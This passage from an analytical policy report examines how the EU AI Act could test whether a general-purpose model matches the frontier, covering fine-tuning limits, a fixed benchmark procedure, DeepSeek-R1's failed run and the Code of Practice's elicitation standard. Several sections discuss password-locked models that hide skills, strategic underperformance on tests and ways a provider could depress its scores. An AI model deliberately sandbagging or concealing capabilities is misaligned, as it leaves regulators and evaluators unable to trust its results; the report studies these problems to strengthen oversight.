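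Experiments support the distinction between revealing a capability and creating one. *Bits That Count* reports that, across several model families and types of task, eliciting an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Language models have billions of parameters, and 100 of them can't store much new knowledge.

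However, the measure depends on the training method, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge, so two laboratories could get different figures for the same model. The tic-tac-toe result would also look like elicitation under this measure, because a winning sequence of moves contains very few bits.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a harder case because nobody outside the company knows how much hacking skill it lacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities and planned to publish its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had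 scored 33%.

Refusal training discourages a model from using a skill but leaves the skill in the weights. Excluding the relevant material from training should prevent the model from learning the skill at all. If a provider really has kept a skill out of a model, Article 3(64) of the Act gives the provider credit for that, because the model can't do the task. A provider that has only suppressed the skill has a much weaker claim to that credit.

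It isn't clear which description fits K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot may have removed the material only from that later training, and the base may still contain whatever Kimi K3 had learned about attacks.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes K3.1 Pro on a few hundred solved hacking exercises and its score rises to 90%. The training may have recovered knowledge already in the base model, or it may have taught the material that Moonshot left out, and the score alone doesn't show which. If K3.1 Pro were password-locked, the tester could compare this score with the one the password unlocks. The nearest substitute is the version that scored 90.5%, but it was trained differently, so matching its score wouldn't show where the skill came from.

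How the score rises would be more informative. If a few examples restored most of the missing 9.5 points, even on kinds of attack they didn't cover, the model probably already had the skill. If the score rose slowly over thousands of examples, and only on similar attacks, the tester was probably teaching the skill. Whether the skill was already there could decide a parity finding. With a hypothetical reference score of 88% and a hypothetical tolerance of 5 points, K3.1 Pro would miss parity at 81% and reach it at 90%.

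### Is a third of the original computation the limit?

EU guidance sets a threshold for when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training computation.

The law firm Freshfields explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model, and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Slaughter and May, another law firm, calls the one-third criterion indicative in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. It adds that when a company modifies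 a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become a provider, the new model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

This limit is far too high to settle whether a fine-tuned model's result describes the original, though a tester could argue that it does because any fine-tuning below the limit leaves the model legally the same. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a third of that computation would be enough for similar training on another 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion worked examples of 1,000 tokens each. Greenblatt and colleagues needed between one example and a few hundred. A third of 10^25 operations is also about 33 times the computation at which a model normally starts to count as general-purpose, so a tester could teach a model a great deal while staying under the limit.

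The high limit makes sense because it is meant to keep most companies that adapt a model from becoming providers. It determines who has which duties, but doesn't indicate where a skill came from.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, even if it includes fine-tuning. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the guidelines' statement that a model's lifecycle "starts with the large pre-training run". If Maier is right that Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base, they could therefore count as one model, although one scored 33% on the hacking test and the other 81%.

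This helps a regulator who wants to use a developer's own helpful-only variant, which is arguably the same model under the law as the released product. But it doesn't justify crediting that model with every skill the developer could add later.

### Can a change in behaviour mark a new model?

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging whether a modified model is new by how much its behaviour has changed. It is one of the six external reports from the Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position. It counts fine-tuning as a modification of the model, but not prompting, scaffolding or tool use. Unlike the guidelines, it would apply the same behavioural test whoever made the change.

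Their preferred method estimates a model's level in four broad cognitive domains before and after the modification, and adds up the differences:

d = Σ |C(original, i) − C(modified, i)|

If d exceeds a threshold, the modified model may count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers.

They also describe a measure of how often two models choose the same answers:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

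A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as two independent models with the same accuracy would.

A password-locked model shows why neither measure can separate eliciting from teaching. Suppose the locked model guesses among four options and is right 25% of the time, and one training example raises this to 90%. The two versions will choose the same option about 25% of the time. Two independent models with those accuracies would agree equally often, so κ is 0. κ therefore shows no similarity between the two versions, even though the locked model already had the skill.

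The preferred method, with its four domains, also has the opposite weakness. Pacchiardi and colleagues say it suits a regulator who wants to ignore improvements on a few tasks. A model could therefore count as "new" after training that unlocked a broad hidden skill, but might not after training that taught it a narrow and dangerous one. The formula also counts losses and gains equally, even though, as the report notes, adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

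| Case | Over a third of the original computation? | Large change across broad domains? | Where the skill came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example unlocks a broad hidden skill | No | Yes | The original model |
| One example teaches a winning game of tic-tac-toe | No | No | The training |
| Thousands of examples teach a narrow new skill | No | Probably not | Mostly the training |

Pacchiardi and colleagues set out to answer a different question, and they explicitly leave aside which changes would turn a model into a systemic-risk model or stop it from being one.

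### Where could a limit go?

A regulator could keep the computation limit but lower it. Both sides can calculate computation in advance, which makes this the easiest limit to enforce. But it would have to be extremely low. For the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, even a thousandth of the original computation would be enough to train on 15 million worked examples of 1,000 tokens each. Training ten times on 500 such examples would use about one three-millionth. Computation also measures only how much training was done, not what the examples contained.

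A limit on the number of examples fits the experiments better. A few hundred were enough for nearly all of Greenblatt and colleagues' tasks, and most needed far fewer. The tic-tac-toe result shows that a limit alone is not enough. The test should also use problems that the examples don't solve, preferably of several kinds. The tester could also give the same examples to a weaker model that is known to lack the skill. If its score rises as much as the candidate's, both models probably learned the skill from the examples.

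This limit works poorly for skills that nobody can demonstrate well. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples, which is likely at the frontier. A tester would then have to reward the model's good attempts instead, and could still miss a skill that the model almost never shows.

The remaining option is to ask what a realistic downstream user could do, such as a small company with a week and a modest budget. This fits the Act's concern with harm, because a skill that anyone can add cheaply is a risk whether fine-tuning revealed it or created it. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent skill, while teaching one takes more information. However, what users can do depends on their access to the model, so this limit would treat open and closed models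 differently, as a test of the deployed product would.

A regulator could avoid this by using the realistic user only to set the budget, then fine-tuning the candidate and the reference model on the same examples, whether or not their weights are public. If a good public dataset raised dozens of models to the same level, the reference model would usually improve too, so the dataset alone would not create parity.

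On the evidence so far, the most defensible of these limits is to fine-tune on no more than a few hundred examples and test the model on unfamiliar problems, though this has no firm basis in the law. Providers could cite Annex XIII's phrase "without additional training" to argue for excluding fine-tuned results altogether, while the Code of Practice mentions fine-tuning as a way to test models already in the class. The tester should therefore report scores from before and after fine-tuning. If the model reaches parity only after training, the Commission can then see how many examples it took and judge whether they revealed an existing skill or taught a new one.

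## Would one fixed test procedure for every model settle the matter?

A limit on fine-tuning settles only one test condition. The tester must still choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and other conditions, and a provider that dislikes the result can dispute each choice. A regulator could prevent many of these disputes through standardised elicitation, which means publishing one procedure in advance and applying it to every model.

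Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed a fixed test procedure for the Joint Research Centre. Their report is much more detailed than the Act or the Commission's guidelines, specifying prompts, tools, a scoring formula and an example threshold. However, it is not a Commission position, and they leave open whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

### The run rules

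The proposed tests come from a set of public benchmarks, four of which consist of questions or short problems. For these four, the model reasons step by step, is given no worked examples, and runs at a temperature of 1, which leaves its word probabilities unchanged.

| Benchmark | Content | Runs | Minimum score to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, with ten options per question | 1 | 65% |
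| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, with four options per question | 3, averaged | 40% |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | 3, averaged | 45% |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 3, averaged | None |

The minimum scores are meant to save money. If a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, the regulator doesn't assume it has high-impact capabilities, and nobody has to run the other tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the minimum scores as illustrative.

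The basket also includes two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for software repair and MLE-bench for machine-learning engineering, in which the model works through a task over many steps. The scaffold must include a bash tool for running commands, a Python tool, and an edit tool for targeted code changes. Every developer should reasonably be expected to be able to provide the scaffold, and it shouldn't be too specific to one benchmark. The agents should also be "not terribly underelicited".

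Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that the best possible scaffolding is unnecessary because they want to find relative differences between models, not the maximum performance of each. Their argument holds only if a better scaffold would help every model about equally, which was not the case in Starace's experiment.

Cost also limits how much a fixed test procedure could settle. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. They would therefore use only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so this part of the test could distinguish a strong agent from a weak one but not two of similar ability.

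### From four scores to one number

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on the four question benchmarks to show how the scores could be combined. They left the agent benchmarks out of this example.

For each benchmark, they subtracted the average score and divided by the spread of scores, so that a benchmark with widely varying results would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. They interpret that sum as general capability. It accounted for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores. Putting the averages, spreads and weights together gives a formula that anyone can apply:

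Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M, G, L and H are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. A total of 0 is the average for the 33 models. The four benchmarks count almost equally once you account for how much the models' scores varied on each. GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier because scores on it varied least.

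The threshold is the total of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks and has a total of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that level.

Hobbhahn and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and say that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. If the reference were o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only that model and o3-mini would qualify.

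The formula also looks more precise than it is. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below the threshold, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have put it above. When Epoch AI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that benchmark 16 times, the average still had an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points. A regulator who used the formula would need a margin around the threshold or a rule for close cases.

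### DeepSeek-R1's failed run

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length before answering. In the example, it came 31st out of 33:

2.60 × 0.499 + 3.27 × 0.071 + 2.30 × 0.265 + 1.98 × 0.226 − 5.25 = −2.66

This put R1 below a version of Llama 2 with only 7 billion parameters, which scored −1.75. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. They call its elicitation "broken" and the exercise a proof of concept, and say a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous.

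R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give about 25%, so something went wrong. QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that reasons at length, probably had a similar problem. It scored 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other benchmarks, and came 32nd. Reasoning models from OpenAI took the top three places.

Following the proposed rules might not have prevented this failure, because they don't specify how many tokens a model may use. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

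The paper's main results don't include the other two benchmarks. DeepSeek reports 97.3% on MATH-500, but that set mixes all five levels of difficulty. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* is a better source for level 5, and it also lists the January version of the model, at 93%. For HumanEval, the calculation below assumes 88.4%, which the original example gives for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base as R1. Each row of the table keeps the replacements from the rows above it.

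| Scores used for DeepSeek-R1 | Total | Reaches 0.99? |
|---|---|---|
| All four from the failed run | −2.66 | No |
| MMLU-Pro replaced with DeepSeek's 84.0% | −1.78 | No |
| GPQA Diamond replaced with DeepSeek's 71.5% | 0.33 | No |
| MATH level 5 replaced with Epoch AI's 93% | 1.86 | Yes |
| HumanEval replaced with the assumed 88.4% | 3.16 | Yes |

DeepSeek's two published scores don't take R1 over the threshold, but the mathematics score does. R1 would still be over it, with a total of 1.41, even if it had failed every HumanEval problem. With the assumed HumanEval score, R1 would move from 31st place to first, just ahead of o3-mini at 3.11.

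This comparison uses DeepSeek's conditions for R1 and different ones for the threshold, so it could be unfair to GPT-4o. DeepSeek ran R1 at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1 and averaged up to 64 answers per question. But its paper also reports GPT-4o's scores, which are 72.6% on MMLU-Pro and 49.9% on GPQA Diamond. With those scores, the threshold rises only to about 1.17, and R1 still passes.

Leaked test questions may also have made DeepSeek's scores somewhat too high. The company removed test questions from its training data by searching for matching strings of words, but it acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases, so benchmarks published before 2024 may have leaked into training. A modest leak wouldn't change the result, because with DeepSeek's other two scores and the failed HumanEval run, R1 would need only about 55% on MATH level 5 to reach the threshold.

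In the tiered version of the procedure, R1's test would have ended after a single run on one benchmark, before the formula was applied, because its 49.9% on MMLU-Pro is below the minimum of 65%.

Ranking R1 first would overstate its abilities. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that on tasks requiring autonomous work, R1 did only slightly better than o1-preview and was roughly level with the frontier of September 2024. R1 was only marginally better than DeepSeek-V3, which scored 1.83 in the example. R1 would probably have ranked lower on the full basket, which includes agent benchmarks, than on the four question benchmarks alone.

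### Random noise and one-sided errors

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude from several robustness tests that their method is "clearly sufficiently robust". In one test, they added random noise to every benchmark score and checked how much the ranking changed. They measured the change with Kendall's tau:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs of models that swap order / all pairs)

A τ of 1 means the order is unchanged. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gave a τ of 0.91, so only about 23 of the 528 pairs swapped places.

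This noise averaged zero, so some of the errors cancelled out when the formula added up the four benchmarks. Even the largest noise tested, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each benchmark, would typically shift a model's total by only about 0.5. Errors of 10 points in the same direction on all four benchmarks would shift it by 1.0.

R1's errors all went in the same direction, because running out of tokens can only lower a score. Its scores were 34 points below the replacement scores on MMLU-Pro, 64 on GPQA Diamond and about 67 on MATH level 5. Together, those three errors lowered its total by 4.5, nearly nine times the typical shift from the largest noise. Averaging more runs wouldn't help, since every run under the same token limit would have the same problem.

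The ranking statistic would also hide such an error, because τ can be high even when the model under investigation is far from its correct place. Moving R1 from 31st place to first in a ranking of 33 models reverses 30 pairs and still gives a τ of 0.89. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe values as low as 0.81 in another test as "pretty stable".

Their other tests removed benchmarks or models from the data. Removing benchmarks can't correct R1's position, because R1 failed on all four. Removing models shows whether the formula depends too heavily on a few of them, but not whether testers ran the models properly.

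A more relevant test would change the conditions for each model near the threshold. A tester could double the token limit, try another reasonable prompt, and check whether the model crosses the threshold. Two simpler checks would have caught R1's problem straight away: counting the answers that were cut off, and looking for scores below the guessing rate. Epoch AI publishes the prompt, response and score for each question in its own tests, and gives R1's results on GPQA Diamond as an example. These records let anyone see whether a model answered wrongly or didn't answer at all.

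### Providers who want a low score

R1's low score was an accident, but a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties could get a low score on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish between strategic underperformance, where the developer makes the model worse at the tests, and strategic under-elicitation, where the developer doesn't change the model but tests it badly.

They would counter underperformance by forbidding providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and by using statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. The authority could also keep some questions secret. A model trained to fail the public questions might then do suspiciously well on the secret ones. Secret questions wouldn't catch a model trained to do badly on a whole subject, such as the password-locked models, because that model would fail them too.

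They also expect providers to worry about their reputations, since customers see these benchmarks as a sign of quality. But a provider could advertise a high score from its best settings and give the regulator a lower one from the official procedure. If the regulator kept the lower score confidential, the provider's reputation wouldn't suffer. Publishing both scores, with the settings for each, would strengthen this deterrent.

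There is some evidence that developers report their scores honestly. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its standardised runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that most were close. But those developers had a reason to report high scores because they were advertising their models, so the comparison is little evidence of what they would do if a low score saved them money.

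Hobbhahn and colleagues think under-elicitation is unlikely on the question benchmarks because the procedure is so detailed, but easier on the agent benchmarks. The procedure doesn't specify a token limit, however, which suggests they are too confident about the question benchmarks. Suppose a provider set a limit that cut off one in eight of GPT-4o's answers on MMLU-Pro, at random. The model's score would fall from 73.5% to about 64%. That is below the minimum for continuing, so the provider could stop testing without breaking any of the stated rules.

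Their strongest safeguard applies when the authority runs its own tests on the model. If the authority gets substantially better results "with the same methods" that the provider claimed to have used, its results take precedence. This would catch a provider that invented a score, or that reported using a good scaffold but used a faulty one.

Repeating a provider's test with its declared settings wouldn't catch a provider that openly used a poor method. If the provider declared a limit of 2,000 tokens, the authority would use the same limit and get the same low score. The safeguard would work better if the authority could also correct any setting that clearly prevented the model from answering, and then apply the corrected setting to the reference model. The authority would need access to the provider's model either way.

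### New models and old rules

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions for running the tests every six months. A model could therefore lose its high-impact status when the threshold rises, as the Act's relative definition allows. They would also retire a benchmark once the three most capable models scored within 1 percentage point of its maximum.

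HumanEval may have stopped separating frontier models before the proposal was published. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that this had happened by May 2025, and their report came out in October. *SEAL* (2026) lists two models at 100% on HumanEval and another at 99.4%. Epoch AI's best recorded scores are now 98% on MATH level 5 and 97% on GPQA Diamond.

A perfect score on all four benchmarks gives a total of 4.90 under the formula, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. Today's leading models would all score just below the maximum, as they did on CAISI's mathematics problems, so the formula would barely distinguish them.

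The most advanced models also improve a lot in six months. The best score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That is about 7 points between updates, slightly more than the difference between o1-mini and the full o1. A threshold set in January could be well behind the frontier by June, and models that no longer match the most advanced ones would then still meet it.

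Regular updates can replace benchmarks that have become too easy, but they help less when a new kind of model doesn't suit the procedure, because nobody knows about the problem until somebody has tested the model. R1 was about a month old when Hobbhahn and colleagues put together their example. Any comparison with the frontier has to include very new models, which are the ones a fixed procedure is most likely to test poorly.

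The wording of a fixed prompt can cause the same trouble. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five OpenAI models with 27 prompts on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough checks. Across prompts, scores varied by 6 to 15 percentage points for the four models that don't reason at length before answering, and by almost 32 for the reasoning model, o3-mini. With the basic prompt, o3-mini scored 59.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 89.6%, but o3-mini's best score was 91.5%, slightly higher than GPT-4.1's best. A regulator who used the basic prompt for every model would have concluded that o3-mini was much worse at programming than GPT-4.1.

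The proposed rules avoid some of these problems. DeepSeek found that worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and the rules exclude them. DeepSeek also found that a temperature of 0, at which a model always chooses the most probable word, made long answers more repetitive and results less stable. The rules' temperature of 1 avoids this too, although DeepSeek used a different setting.

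The required tools could still suit some models badly. DeepSeek's paper says that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. The company obtained R1's 49.2% score on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, software that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting it choose its own commands. R1 might have scored much lower with the proposed bash, Python and edit tools. Part of that drop would reflect a real weakness, since a model that can't operate a terminal is less capable in an important way, but the lower score would also hide R1's ability to repair software.

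Some rules could specify a result instead of a setting. For example, the procedure could require testers to raise the token limit until the model finishes at least 99% of its answers, up to some maximum cost. This would give every model a fair chance to answer, which is more relevant to what a model can do than giving every model the same amount of text. Slow, verbose models would be more expensive to test, and the regulator would have to report that cost beside the score.

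Even a well-run basket of tests could miss a model with a narrow but dangerous skill, since the formula rewards general ability. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, suggests combining capability tests with separate tests for specific harms. The harm tests could show that a model is dangerous even if it is behind the frontier, but they wouldn't show that it matches the most advanced models.

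### What a fixed procedure would still be good for

Without common rules, even simple scores are hard to compare. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI measured 55%, and Hobbhahn and colleagues measured 56%. Epoch AI attributes the gap between its result and Anthropic's to evaluation settings, but can't identify the exact cause because testers often don't report their prompts and temperatures. In the formula, those 10 points count for 0.33, more than six times the distance between Mistral Large and the threshold.

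A fixed procedure is also predictable and fairly cheap. A small developer could run the tests, put the results into the formula, and know whether it would likely have to notify the Commission. That would be particularly useful to a provider below the compute threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could publish ready-made tests in Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, so providers wouldn't have to write their own.

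These advantages are strongest for models far from the line. A model that scores 30% on MMLU-Pro when all its answers are complete is very unlikely to match the frontier, and a more elaborate test would waste money. For a model near the line, or one that works in an unfamiliar way, the fixed result should start the inquiry. Either side could then propose a change to the settings, explain why the standard ones don't suit the model, and run the reference model with the same freedom to adapt. This would bring back some of the disputes that a fixed procedure is meant to prevent, but they would concern a few documented changes instead of the whole test.

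The European Commission does not appear to have adopted any part of the proposal, including its run rules, formula and threshold. Its guidelines let providers submit benchmark results but do not require this procedure. The Commission could adopt such a test through a delegated act under Article 51, but by February 2026 it had given the criteria for systemic-risk models a low priority. LexisNexis reported that it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026.

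Delegated acts may also be too slow for the details. The European Parliament and the Council can object to them, so a new act every six months would be cumbersome. The Commission could instead use a delegated act to set the general method and the rules for changing it, and publish the current benchmarks, token limits and reference model separately. The act itself would still have to contain every choice that the law reserves for legislation.

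## Should the stricter testing rules for already classified models apply to classification?

The Commission has no detailed rules for testing whether a model matches the frontier. However, the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets a demanding standard for elicitation for models already in the systemic-risk class. The Commission could fill the gap in the Act by using the same standard for classification.

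### What signing the Code involves

Nine independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance with the Act by other means. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

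The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code restricts innovation, but Euronews (2025) noted that Meta must still obey the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list either. Many signatories are far from the frontier, and the safety chapter is relevant only to those with a systemic-risk model.

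### What Appendix 3.2 asks for

Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deceives its testers, such as by underperforming on purpose. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of systemic-risk models already accept. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors test the same way.

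The appendix gives examples of suitable techniques. Testers can adjust "test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools", fine-tune the model, or improve their prompts. A signatory doesn't have to use all of them.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. Testers can increase it by allowing longer reasoning or more attempts, but this doesn't always improve a model's results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on hacking tests in Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, than without it, so a careful tester has to test with and without extended reasoning.

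Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. A tester with an ordinary customer's limit might have to make fewer attempts or cut a long task short. Prompt engineering means rewriting a request and trying again.

The appendix sets no limit on fine-tuning and doesn't distinguish between revealing a skill the model already has and teaching it a new one. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" what a model can do, so that testers can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". This definition suits a risk assessment, because a skill that criminals can add cheaply is dangerous even if the original model lacked it. It is less suitable for deciding what the original model could do.

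Signatories must also meet two minimum requirements. One is to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the scenario is a criminal gang attacking hospitals, the testers must be at least as good as the gang at getting the model to hack. The Code doesn't specify how skilled misuse actors are at this. It gives more detail about outsiders who might steal a model's weights, comparing them to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

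The other requirement is to match the model's expected use, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes products the provider is planning. It also includes products built on similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that sells only a plain chatbot may therefore have to test its model with access to a terminal, because coding agents built on similar models have it.

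This is the closest of the three candidate standards to maximal elicitation, but the Code doesn't set a total budget. Appendix 3.4 requires adequate time and computation, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods. It also calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates", and such a check would have caught DeepSeek-R1's failed run.

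### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation in their tests for dangerous capabilities. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described their methods, and the comparison lists nothing for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported using extended reasoning, various tools, five attempts at long virology tasks, and prompts it had improved after studying the model's failures. Google reported 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges. It also mentioned custom training, scaffolding and prompting, but didn't specify which tests used them.

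*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three detailed model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a reporting standard called STREAM. All three had gaps, and a detailed list of elicitation conditions was among the weaker items in each.

By June 2026, Meta was also describing several methods. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI reported only one method, using versions with safeguards removed, and that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral reported none. The table summarises what the other five developers disclosed.

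| Model | Attempts and reasoning | Scaffolds and tools | Versions that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Extended reasoning in most weapons-related tests; 10 trials per task on Cybench | Biology tools, search, a simulated part of the Firefox browser | Weapons-related and AI research tests |
| GPT-5.5 | Up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges | Linux computer with hacking tools, web browser | Given to outside testers |
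| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think mode | Command line and Python, as described for Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Up to 30 attempts per task on Cybench | Linux computer with hacking tools, biology software | Weapons-related and social engineering tests |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Not reported | Not reported | Dual-use capability tests |

Whether a company signed the Code is a poor predictor of what it publishes. Meta refused to sign but described its tests in some detail, while Mistral signed and disclosed nothing about elicitation. Mistral may still have complied with the Code, because the safety chapter covers only systemic-risk models and the full reports go to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce risk.

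Some of the disclosed test conditions were far from maximal. Anthropic ran its hacking tests of Claude Opus 4.7 with default settings and extended reasoning off, although the model had a separate tool for thinking between steps. It still solved 96% of the Cybench tasks on a single attempt, so better elicitation could have added little to that score. Meta ran sensitive biological and chemical tests without external tools, so the results give only a lower bound on what Muse Spark can do. That was enough for Meta's purpose, because the model had already reached the company's "high risk" threshold, but it would be less useful for measuring the distance between two models.

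OpenAI generally uses its safety results for GPT-5.5 as a guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation running in parallel. It tests Pro separately when it thinks the extra computation could matter. This saves money, but a regulator who wanted to use GPT-5.5 as a reference model would have to find out which setting produced each score.

Anthropic's system cards for two later models separate ability from safeguards. In the summary of the Claude Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, Anthropic explains that the hacking results are for the model without safeguards. In July, Anthropic reported tests of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The released version refused, which revealed little about its ability. A helpful-only variant also fell well short, which is much better evidence that the model lacked the skill.

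Anthropic has also looked for deliberate underperformance, the other problem that Appendix 3.2 covers. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company says it drew 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This check takes little effort, but it could miss skilful underperformance, because the errors would look like ordinary mistakes.

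Neither of the Future of Life Institute's comparisons lists a developer that fine-tuned a model to raise its score on a particular dangerous task. The training they mention mostly produces versions that refuse less. The summaries may omit some methods, but the absence is notable because fine-tuning is one of the Code's examples and was the only method that recovered hidden coding skills in Hofstätter and colleagues' experiments. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that companies often underestimate their models for simpler reasons, such as failing to provide crucial tools.

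### Strict testing comes only after classification

Signatories must run the tests in Appendix 3.2 only on models already classified as posing systemic risk. Classification itself has no such standard beyond the Act's reference to "appropriate" tools and methodologies.

The candidate in the earlier worked comparison scored 60 by default and 78 when well elicited, while the frontier model scored 70 and 80. Suppose the candidate is below the compute threshold and its provider tests both models with default settings. The provider finds its model 10 points behind, concludes that it has no extra duties, and stops testing. A test that met the Code's standard might have put the model only 2 points behind, but the provider would have to run that test only if it had already concluded that it did have extra duties.

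This is less of a problem for models above the threshold, because the law presumes that they belong in the class. The problem returns when a provider contests the presumption with its own benchmark results, because a provider whose challenge succeeds never has to run the stricter tests.

Some tests of already classified models are also lighter. During development, signatories can run quick automated evaluations that don't follow Appendix 3. They must complete the full assessment before the model reaches the market.

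### The case for using one standard

The Act and the Code both use the word "capabilities". Samwald and colleagues adopt the Act's definitions where they exist, and their appendix on systemic risks reproduces its definition of high-impact capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on benchmarks and the Code, summarises capabilities in the Code as what a model "can do". Developers use the word similarly. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking capability, its *Safety overview* (2026) described what the model could do "with the right tools and access". It would be odd for a model to have a capability when its provider assesses risk but not when the Commission classifies the model.

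The Code separates a model's capabilities from its affordances, meaning what its setting allows it to do, but this is no reason to test without tools. Although access to tools is an affordance, the ability to use them is a capability, and a tester can't measure how well a model uses a terminal without giving it one.

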